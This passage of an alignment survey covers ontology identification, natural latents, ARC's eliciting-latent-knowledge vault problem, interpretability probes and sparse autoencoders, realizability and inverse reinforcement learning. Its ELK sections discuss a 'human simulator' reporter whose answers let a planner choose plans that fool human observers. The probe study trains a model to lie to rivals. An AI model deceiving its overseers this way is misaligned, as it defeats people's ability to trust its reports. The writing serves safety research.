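But a description can also fail to match something that does exist. A model could store the eight possible combinations of *s*, *r* and *v* as a single number from 0 to 7. It would predict the readings just as well, but none of its variables would fit the description. Hibbard's agent avoids this because he limits it to models made of true-or-false variables, so its designers have again chosen the format in advance. The sealed box has the opposite problem, because any description of the diamond state based on the model's predictions will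 fit B′ and C′ equally well.

Hibbard expects the designers of real agents to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health in its own model. He assumes that the utility function includes an algorithm for this but does not discuss how it would work, although finding such an algorithm is most of the ontology identification problem.

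### Natural latents

Some concepts may be easier to carry across than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its concept will translate into another agent's model before it has seen that model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. To explain those predictions, each uses latent variables, quantities that the agent infers without observing them directly. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

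- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

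The translation theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent translates because Bob's latent determines Alice's. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Alice's latent Λ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. These two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so Bob's latent must determine Λ. Conversely, a latent that is guaranteed to translate must satisfy redundancy. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, so Λ would have to be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so Λ would have to be a function of X₂ too.

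If *g* is the function that turns Bob's latent into Alice's, then a utility function *U* defined on her latent becomes U∘g in his model. This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, but here a theorem guarantees that *g* exists. Alice can compute *g* by taking a value of Bob's latent, using his model to generate an example of X₁, and working out her own latent from that example.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for approximation errors, which they illustrate with a coin of unknown bias. Carol initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, then flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first. It roughly satisfies redundancy, because either batch reveals the bias to within about 0.03.

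Their calculation uses a cruder quantity, the median of the first batch, which shows only whether most flips were heads. Carol can nearly always work it out from the second batch. On average 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Most of this comes from coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half, about 6% of the possibilities, for which the two batches may well have different medians. The theorem adds the error in mediation, which is 0, to twice the error in redundancy. So the coin's bias, like any other latent that makes the two batches independent, must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits.

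The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation badly. If Carol knows only that most flips were heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch still gives her reason to expect about 900 in the second. The median translates anyway, because the argument for translation requires Alice's quantity to satisfy redundancy, but only Bob's has to satisfy mediation. A goal can therefore refer to something that captures just a little of what X₁ and X₂ have in common, provided that it can be determined from either one alone.

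The theorem is part of a larger research programme, in which Wentworth's main conjecture is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Harwood's critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on some of the compact summaries that are useful for prediction. Unlike the theorem, which covers only which concepts would translate, the hypothesis is about which concepts minds really use. Wentworth and Lorell link the two informally. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with little capacity to pass information along should tend to compute it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must cope with unreliable inputs should tend to track it. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives formal proofs of several of the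 programme's earlier results and criticises its progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

### Whether the things people value qualify

A stone's material satisfies redundancy, because either of two chips from opposite ends is enough to show that the stone is diamond. The contents of the sealed box do not satisfy it, because no reading distinguishes diamond from glass. The theorem gives no guarantee there, which is a better result than de Blanc's perfect score for the swapped map. The theorem also doesn't help with ARC's vault if the thief's fake looks real to every camera.

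Many things people care about may resemble the vault. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* observes that humans often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining. A plausible example is whether a patient who cannot move is in pain, since a heart monitor or a brain scan may not be enough to tell.

A defender could answer that X₁ and X₂ can be any two parts of the world about which both agents make predictions, including the positions of molecules that nobody has measured, and not just sensor readings. A parent's love for a child shows in thousands of separate acts, and a large sample of them, from any period, might be enough to infer it. But this helps only with things that leave many traces, and people also care about things that don't, such as a brief pain that nobody reports and the sufferer forgets.

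The requirement that Alice and Bob make identical predictions is a more serious limitation for ontological crises, since an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better than the old one. In de Blanc's corridor, an agent that starts at the left end expects to reach the right end after three moves under the old model and after four under the new one, so the theorem does not apply to those predictions. In the same discussion, one of the paper's two authors concedes that the theorems are not always robust when the agents agree only roughly, but says that a version built on Solomonoff's theory of prediction is robust and that there are probably other ways around the problem. Until one of them is worked out for realistic agents, the guarantee is strongest for concepts that concern only what the old model already predicted correctly.

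The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and critics suspect that human concepts enter here. A commenter on an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, objects that the approach starts from the conclusion that dogs are things and works backwards. Thermodynamics, by contrast, began with the question of how heat moves things and developed its abstractions later. The commenter concedes that everyone must use some of their own concepts.

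Wentworth's *Three Kinds of Ontological Foundations* (2025) partly answers this objection. He asks why a water bottle seems like a natural concept while its left half does not, and treats guaranteed translation as one of three possible kinds of answer. The second would come from the environment. For example, chaotic motion in a gas wipes out everything about its starting state except a few quantities like temperature. The third would come from the internal structure that training tends to produce in minds. Ideally, he writes, all three would pick out the same concepts. One commenter doubts that the third will match human concepts, because people divide up the world differently in different contexts.

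Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls natural latents a first answer to whether two models that make the same predictions must have variables that translate into each other. He also points to condensation, a parallel theory by Sam Eisenstat. According to the forum post *Condensation and Relevance*, condensation too assumes that agents agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and tries to derive shared abstract concepts from that agreement.

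The theory of natural latents is also unfinished. An earlier version used a weaker, probabilistic form of redundancy, which applies to more real cases but gives less satisfying guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists, one of the stronger kind does too, even when the conditions hold only approximately. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof and said the question was open again. When asked how the work might be applied to AI safety, one of them replied that anyone trying to use it directly on large language models is "probably very deeply confused", and that the plan is to complete a general theory of agency first.

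## Finding human concepts inside trained neural networks

Many researchers have started from trained networks instead of waiting for a complete theory. Training adjusts a network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its outputs score well, and nobody chooses which objects or states the network will represent. When the network runs, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. If the network has a concept of diamond, it is some pattern in these activations.

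A network may contain a pattern that corresponds to a human concept, but whether people can read it out and whether the system's goal refers to it are separate questions. For example, a vault controller might track where a diamond is, and its builders might be able to read the location from its activations, while the controller still chooses plans based on what the camera will show.

### The vault and its reporter

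Christiano and colleagues imagine a guarded vault with so many sensors and actuators that no person could operate it. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating from that model.

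The search may settle on a plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, because the resulting video looks perfect. But if the predictor's output shows that video because of the fake, information about the fake must be somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such information. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The builders train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to answer the questions confidently, and hope that its answers will also be truthful on other scenes.

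Christiano and colleagues illustrate how this could fail by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, checks those points for the diamond and converts the result into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

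| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | What a careful person would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Gone | Present | Present |

Training uses only scenes like the first two, where people can be sure of the answer. Both reporters match every label in these scenes, so the data doesn't favour the honest one. Labelling errors favour the human simulator. If people overlook a subtle trick in 10 of 1,000 training scenes, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator that gets every scene right matches only 990.

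The reporter is meant to read out knowledge, but it also affects the goal, because the search would use its answers to choose plans. If the reporter were a human simulator, the search would again favour plans that fool people.

### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

A natural remedy is to improve the labels by having a person operate the vault, invent ways to tamper with the camera and label the results, including those of tricks that an observer would miss. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who thinks of every trick a human could invent. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains the predictor, may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process that also explains it to people. The operator could also adopt whatever model predicts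 best, but that model might have no variable for diamonds, and the operator would have to find the diamond in it before labelling anything.

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" only for the simplest form of this last difficulty, in which the learned model is probabilistic and corresponds somehow to the human model, and someone has to find the correspondence. They could not say whether it made up 5% or 50% of what remained of the ELK problem. They worry less about a clean shift from atoms to quantum fields than about a messy model whose parts no human would recognise as abstractions.

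Other proposals keep the labels and penalise the reporter for how it computes its answers. A penalty on complexity may favour the translator when the predictor is small, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. That model has a fixed size, but the translator may have to grow with the predictor, so the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough. A penalty on using late stages of the predictor's computation looks more promising, because the predictor computes that a theft has happened before it computes the final video. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as either fact is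 settled will say the diamond is safe, even if the thief then takes it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a prize for new ideas. One group of entries added training tasks that would expose a reporter that contained a model of human judgment. ARC's *ELK prize results* argues that the human simulator could be scrambled so that it still answers the original questions but is useless for the added tasks. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, the scrambled version could also be much simpler and faster than translation.

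ARC rejects a strategy if there is a single conceivable counterexample. These failures therefore mean that nobody has a strategy that is guaranteed to work, but they do not establish how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The same is true of a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The theorem concerns an evaluator who rewards whichever answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may still produce the simulator.

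In practice, training finds some solutions more easily than others, but which ones remains an open question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to influence the result by training a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that the model can extrapolate to an ideal evaluator. This might help, but the model could also end up simulating an unusually well-informed person.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so the ambiguity remains even when there is nothing to translate. They also prove, more generally, that if the same actions are best for two goals in every training situation, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

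### What a safe automatic method would imply

ARC asked for feedback on ontology identification, and one response, debated on LessWrong, works out what a solution would imply. It considers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set of cases in which the question has an objective answer. Some of these cases are easy, meaning that people can recognise them and answer perfectly. An automated ontology identifier takes labelled easy cases and a predictor that already computes what is needed in an accessible form, and it returns a reporter that answers the question. The reporter must be safe, so it can never answer yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. It must also generalise by answering yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

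Because the reporter is safe, any yes it gives outside the easy set is correct. The builders can therefore add that case to the easy set, train another predictor and repeat. If they can always find a suitable predictor while any true yes remains outside the easy set, the process can stop only when none remains. The combined reporters would then answer every case correctly, although the builders started with a finite number of easy examples. The response does not prove that the process would get that far.

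Its authors doubt that such a method can exist, because the labels contained no information about human values. They imagine an operation that turns a dog into its mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its molecules have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm that anyone cares about. A method could try to avoid such cases, but they argue that recognising them would also require an understanding of human values. They have not formally proved that such a method is impossible, and they accept that people might still find human concepts in a network by studying it piece by piece.

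One commenter objects that the definitions exclude cases in which the question is ambiguous, even though the worry about values depends on those cases. Answering only the unambiguous cases need not require any knowledge of values, and if the ambiguous ones are included, there is little reason to expect that suitable predictors exist. Another commenter would let the reporter answer "ambiguous", since a planner can still choose a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe. A third expects the process to stop at some region around the examples, such as their logical consequences, where nobody doubts how the concept applies.

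The charge of changing the subject seems right, at least for ARC's purposes, because ARC asks only for clear cases. The argument also assumes perfect safety. If each round had a 1% chance of admitting a false yes, the chance of at least one error in 100 rounds would be 63%, and the error would carry over into later rounds. The authors suspect that a much weaker guarantee would still support their argument, but do not show it. A method that was very reliable but not perfectly safe could be useful without becoming an oracle.

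### Whether different networks learn the same thing

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If this is true, the networks' concepts might match human ones too, and a translation that worked for one network might work for the next.

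*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. Wide networks can look similar by chance, and deep networks have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled which image went with which text and measured how much similarity remained.

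The result depended on the kind of similarity. Linear centred kernel alignment compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the samples. The correction lowered its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of a sample's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on a common global structure.

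*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion about global structure. The global measures that lost their trend also depended on distances, so the comparison did not separate the effect of measuring global structure from the effect of measuring distances. The researchers instead connected all the samples in each network by the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. This global measure still tended to rise with the models' capacity after the correction. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend flattened, both for these links and for nearest neighbours. The evidence therefore favours convergence on which samples belong together, locally and globally, with much weaker agreement on distances.

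This is indirect evidence that shared concepts are present, but it does not identify them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that two systems may organise information alike without this settling what their representations are about. For example, two networks that watch the vault could agree perfectly by grouping together all the videos that show a diamond on the pedestal, real or fake. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. The measurements also do not show how to read out a particular concept, and they do not involve goals.

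### Probes outside their training data

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading out a concept. Researchers record a network's activations on labelled examples and fit a weighted sum of those activations to predict the label. They often score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

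In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built something close to ARC's two reporters. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the task calls for, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either.

On conversations with rivals, where the truth and the expected answer differ, such a probe averaged 0.006 over three training runs of Gemma-2-9B. It had the truth almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was present and a linear probe could read it. The first score alone could wrongly suggest that the model had erased or hidden the truth.

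Ambiguous labels do not always cause a reversal. In two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Ordinary validation may not reveal whether a reversal has occurred. Jayabahu fitted two probes to Llama-3.1-8B that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

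The successful probe had advantages that the vault's builders would lack. It learned from about twice as many examples, including correct labels for conversations in which the model lied. Nobody could supply such labels for a theft that no human can detect. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the input rather than a conclusion the model had drawn. Jayabahu did not test whether the model used the information, so the experiment is evidence only that it was present and could be read out.

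Probes also fail on more varied data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of five ordinary types of truth worked well on the other four but missed sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on an unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, which suggests that a general signal of truth was present and that the narrowly trained probes had missed it.

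Fitting probes to fewer, better-chosen directions may also help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) derives those directions from activations recorded while a model plays harmless and harmful characters. Probes for deception and sycophancy fitted to these directions carried over to new datasets better than probes fitted to the raw activations. Both remedies make readout more reliable, but they were tested only on datasets that people could label.

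### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a network without labeled examples. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one meaningful feature.

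Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first used artificial activations made from a known list. The list had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, four leading autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, and nearly all the features they found were common ones. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%. Sparse autoencoders would therefore be most likely to miss features for rare events, such as an expert theft.

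The researchers then trained autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with versions whose dictionaries or activation patterns stayed at or near random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on a test of feature interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, against 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The network may still contain the concepts, since the experiment tests only the tool for reading them out.

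A network can represent a concept that autoencoders recover only imperfectly, as a comparison on photographs illustrates. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that a classifier trained with labels on the original representation reached an F1 score of 0.998, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and 1 is perfect. The best combinations of features from two kinds of autoencoder reached 0.897 and 0.752. The gap is partly due to the classifier having more help from labels. These scores also come from data similar to the training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested how well autoencoder features and linear probes detected whether a question was answerable, and the results of both varied widely on new datasets.

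Methods for finding concepts can fail on new combinations of familiar ones. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never 1 with 3. Even an autoencoder trained on the correct answers could not reconstruct the missing pair. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately for each input, recovered all three. This suggests that better readout methods are needed, rather than that the concepts are absent, although a toy example with known features is far easier to analyse than a language model.

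### World models or collections of heuristics

Readout methods assume that a network contains a coherent model to read. A network that predicts the camera picture through thousands of separate rules of thumb may have no single record of where the diamond is. An early result on the board game Othello suggested that networks can form coherent models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) recounts that a network trained only on lists of moves represented the state of the whole board in its activations, where linear probes could read it with over 99% accuracy.

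Later experiments gave reasons to doubt that language models learn a consistent model of the world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that researchers trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A model with a consistent street map could have found a way around. The article concludes that today's generative systems seem to learn "bags of heuristics", rules that work in particular situations but don't fit together.

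*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for a world model by giving a network a little data on a new task and examining how it extrapolates. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths very accurately. But when the researchers had it predict forces, the formula that best fitted its answers was nonsensical and did not resemble Newton's law of gravity. Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee that a network contains the concepts a physicist would use. The Manhattan and orbit networks each learned one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about large models trained on much broader data.

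Results on stories are more favourable. Entity tracking means following where things are and what state they are in over the course of a text. In a 2023 test with objects in boxes, Kim and Schuster found that models trained purely on text failed at it, even with 175 billion parameters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) finds that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities and that they outperform people on naturalistic narratives. Good performance suggests that a model contains the relevant information, but it does not show what form that information takes.

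*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a representation counts as a world model only if it can be recovered from the activations and also helps cause the network's predictions. In the experiment, a model reads a list of fruit names produced by a random walk over a hidden map. It then sees pairs such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit lies two steps to the right of the first. To continue the pattern, it has to work out the map and use it. The study finds that such examples lead the model to use the map, which suggests that a network can hold a representation without relying on it for every task.

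The evidence so far suggests that networks represent some domains coherently and handle others with rules that cover only some cases. A representation can drive a system's predictions without being what its goal refers to. For example, ARC's predictor could use the diamond's true location to forecast the video, while the search scored plans only by the forecast video. To find out what the goal refers to, an experimenter could change the system's internal record of the diamond's location, hold its video forecast fixed, and see whether it chooses a different plan.

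## What goes wrong when the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses

An agent whose goal refers to the real diamond can still guard the wrong stone if its hypotheses leave out what is happening. The sorting machine had no hypothesis about moissanite, so it became 99.5% certain of a falsehood even though it applied Bayes' rule correctly. The realizability assumption excludes such cases by requiring that π(h) > 0 when *h* is the true environment, where π(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis *h*.

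### Why small agents lack the true hypothesis

Realizability is a consistent assumption for a single learner, but may not be when the world reacts to what the learner believes. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a mapmaker who must draw the final route of a road still under construction. If the builders see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

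Learners who respond to each other can end up with hypotheses that leave out the truth. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class *H*. A strategy that does well against everything in *H* may itself fall outside *H*. If Bob uses one that does, Alice's hypotheses do not include his strategy. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on repeated games assumes that this does not happen.

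An agent's hypotheses can also exclude the truth when nobody is reacting to the agent, because its computing power is limited. Suppose it can spend a million steps of computation on each decision and has to consult 1,000 hypotheses. Each hypothesis then gets 1,000 steps on average. If none may use more than that, the class excludes every environment whose next event takes more steps to compute, including any room that contains a second copy of the agent. Faster hardware does not help if the copy has it too. Kosoy and Pathak state more generally that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. AIXI meets this condition for computable worlds, but only because AIXI is uncomputable.

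### The guarantee that survives

One guarantee about prediction holds without realizability. A forecaster's log loss on an event is −ln *p* nats, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is 0.693 nats if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 nats if it was 1%.

A Bayesian agent's forecast is an average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities. Multiplying its successive forecasts together gives the probability that the agent assigned in advance to the whole sequence of evidence *e*:

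$$M(e)=\sum_{h}\pi(h)\,h(e)$$

Here h(e) is the probability of the sequence under hypothesis *h*. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and M(e) ≥ π(h)h(e). Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

$$-\ln M(e)\;\le\;-\ln h(e)+\ln\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The left side is the agent's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of *h*. If *h* has a prior of one in a thousand, the agent's total loss can therefore exceed that of *h* by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however many forecasts it makes. The derivation does not assume that any hypothesis is true.

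Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of hypotheses as experts and their probabilities as trust. An expert who keeps forecasting better than the agent gains trust until the agent in effect copies it. The bound guarantees that AIXI's forecasts compete with those of every computable predictor, whatever the world is like, so Demski and Garrabrant object to the common description of AIXI as assuming that the world is computable.

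### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The bound is relative, so it guarantees little when every hypothesis is bad. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 1/4 of the time and 3/4 of the time, with equal priors. Heads is three times as likely under the 3/4 hypothesis, so each head multiplies the odds in its favour by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After *H* heads and *T* tails, the odds are 3^(H−T).

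With a fair coin, the difference H − T is a random walk. It returns to zero again and again but also moves arbitrarily far in both directions, so the agent's beliefs swing back and forth forever. At most moments the agent is nearly certain of something false. After 100 flips, heads and tails differ by at least four with 76% probability, which makes the odds at least 81 to 1 in favour of one wrong hypothesis. More evidence makes the certainty more extreme, because the typical difference grows with the square root of the number of flips and is around 100 after 10,000 flips.

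While the agent is nearly certain of either hypothesis, its expected loss per flip is

$$\tfrac12\ln\tfrac43+\tfrac12\ln 4\approx 0.837$$

The truth would lose only ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on each flip. The agent's average loss tends to 0.837 nats per flip, and over the first 1,000 flips it loses about 130 nats more than the truth would. The bound still holds, since the agent's total loss never exceeds that of the better of its two hypotheses by more than 0.693 nats. An agent that ignored the evidence and kept its equal priors would have forecast 50% every time and matched the truth exactly.

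### Calibration, hidden variables and causes

Demski and Garrabrant list several other failures that can occur despite good relative log loss. One is poor calibration, as when the coin agent's 75% forecasts come true only half the time. Another is misestimating a latent variable such as the coin's bias, which the agent nearly always puts close to 1/4 or 3/4.

Estimates of an average can be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose a lottery ticket pays a billion dollars with probability one in a million and nothing otherwise, so its mean value is $1,000. A hypothesis that puts the chance at one in two million halves the mean, yet its expected log loss is only about 0.0000002 nats per draw higher than the true hypothesis's. An agent that must choose among false hypotheses could easily favour this one because it predicts something else very slightly better.

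An agent can also get causes wrong. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings storms. If an agent's hypotheses omit air pressure, it may conclude that the needle causes the storms. Its forecasts will still be excellent as long as it only watches, but it will fail if it tries to prevent storms by holding the needle still.

The barometer also helps explain why the bound for predictions gives no similar bound for actions. The prediction bound covers only forecasts of what the agent actually observed, and an agent that never tries an action gets no evidence about its result. Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. If the environment is a random draw from AIXI's prior, AIXI earns the highest expected reward, but this follows almost directly from its definition. One variant picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion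 to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. This variant eventually does well in any environment that a program with access to coin flips could generate.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable reasoner that starts with a prior over mathematics and updates on each theorem it proves therefore cannot have a correct hypothesis. According to Demski and Garrabrant, its beliefs also oscillate wildly and do not approach reasonable estimates.

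### Why behaviour does not reveal what people want

Christiano's alternative to hand-written goals was for agents to learn goals from people, which requires hypotheses about people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for what happens, that would explain it. The program needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. The usual models assume that people choose the best action, or choose it with some random noise.

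Suppose Ann sets her alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning. She may want to get up early but lack the willpower, or she may want to sleep late and enjoy making plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity arises for any behavior. They represent a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which includes all the person's rationality and biases and turns the reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. Even a learner that knew exactly what Ann would do in every situation therefore could not rule out any reward function.

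Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity favours absurd ones. Three pairs fit any behaviour at all:

- a person who wants nothing and behaves this way regardless;
- a perfectly rational person who wants only to do exactly what she does;
- a perfectly irrational person who always picks the worst action and hates doing exactly what she does.

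Any explanation of Ann must contain enough information to generate her behaviour. These three explanations add almost nothing to that information, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing every desire and the whole planner in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of nearly the same length. These results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in most ordinary languages.

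Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that a sensible account of Ann would be longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined what counts as a sensible account.

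Yet people judge each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as rational, and that they did not learn these normative assumptions from observation alone. A program would need such assumptions too. So far, Ann's real planner and reward are in the hypothesis class, and the problem is choosing among hypotheses. But to supply the assumptions, designers must commit to some model of human behaviour, and any model they can write down will be wrong about people in some respects.

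### How much a slightly wrong model of people matters

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

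One of their results concerns the discount factor, which determines how much less a person values a reward that comes a step later. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, there is no guarantee under the standard behavioural models that the error will be below 0.5. This result covers every environment except those where actions make no difference.

Their illustration is a world with three states, in which a person can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. The following numbers are invented. The first leg of the detour is worth 1 to a man, and the second leg and the direct route are each worth 0. His discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.95. The learner could explain his behaviour with a reward of −94 for the first leg and 100 for the second. At a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is then worth −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1, so this reward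 fits his choices perfectly, including how often noise sends him the direct way. At 0.90, the detour is worth −94 + 0.90 × 100 = −4. A robot that planned for him with the learned reward and the correct discount factor would therefore take the direct route and skip the stop he likes.

A better estimate of the discount factor would not rule out such errors. If the learner assumed 0.901, rewards of −1,801 and 2,000 would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how the environment works. In their example, two reward functions both favour moving right on a slippery floor, so they are indistinguishable there, but on a firm floor one favours moving right and the other left. A learner that observes someone on a slippery floor and believes it is firm could infer the opposite of what the person wants. Mistakes about how noisy people's choices are do not cause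 this problem, because they only rescale the inferred reward.

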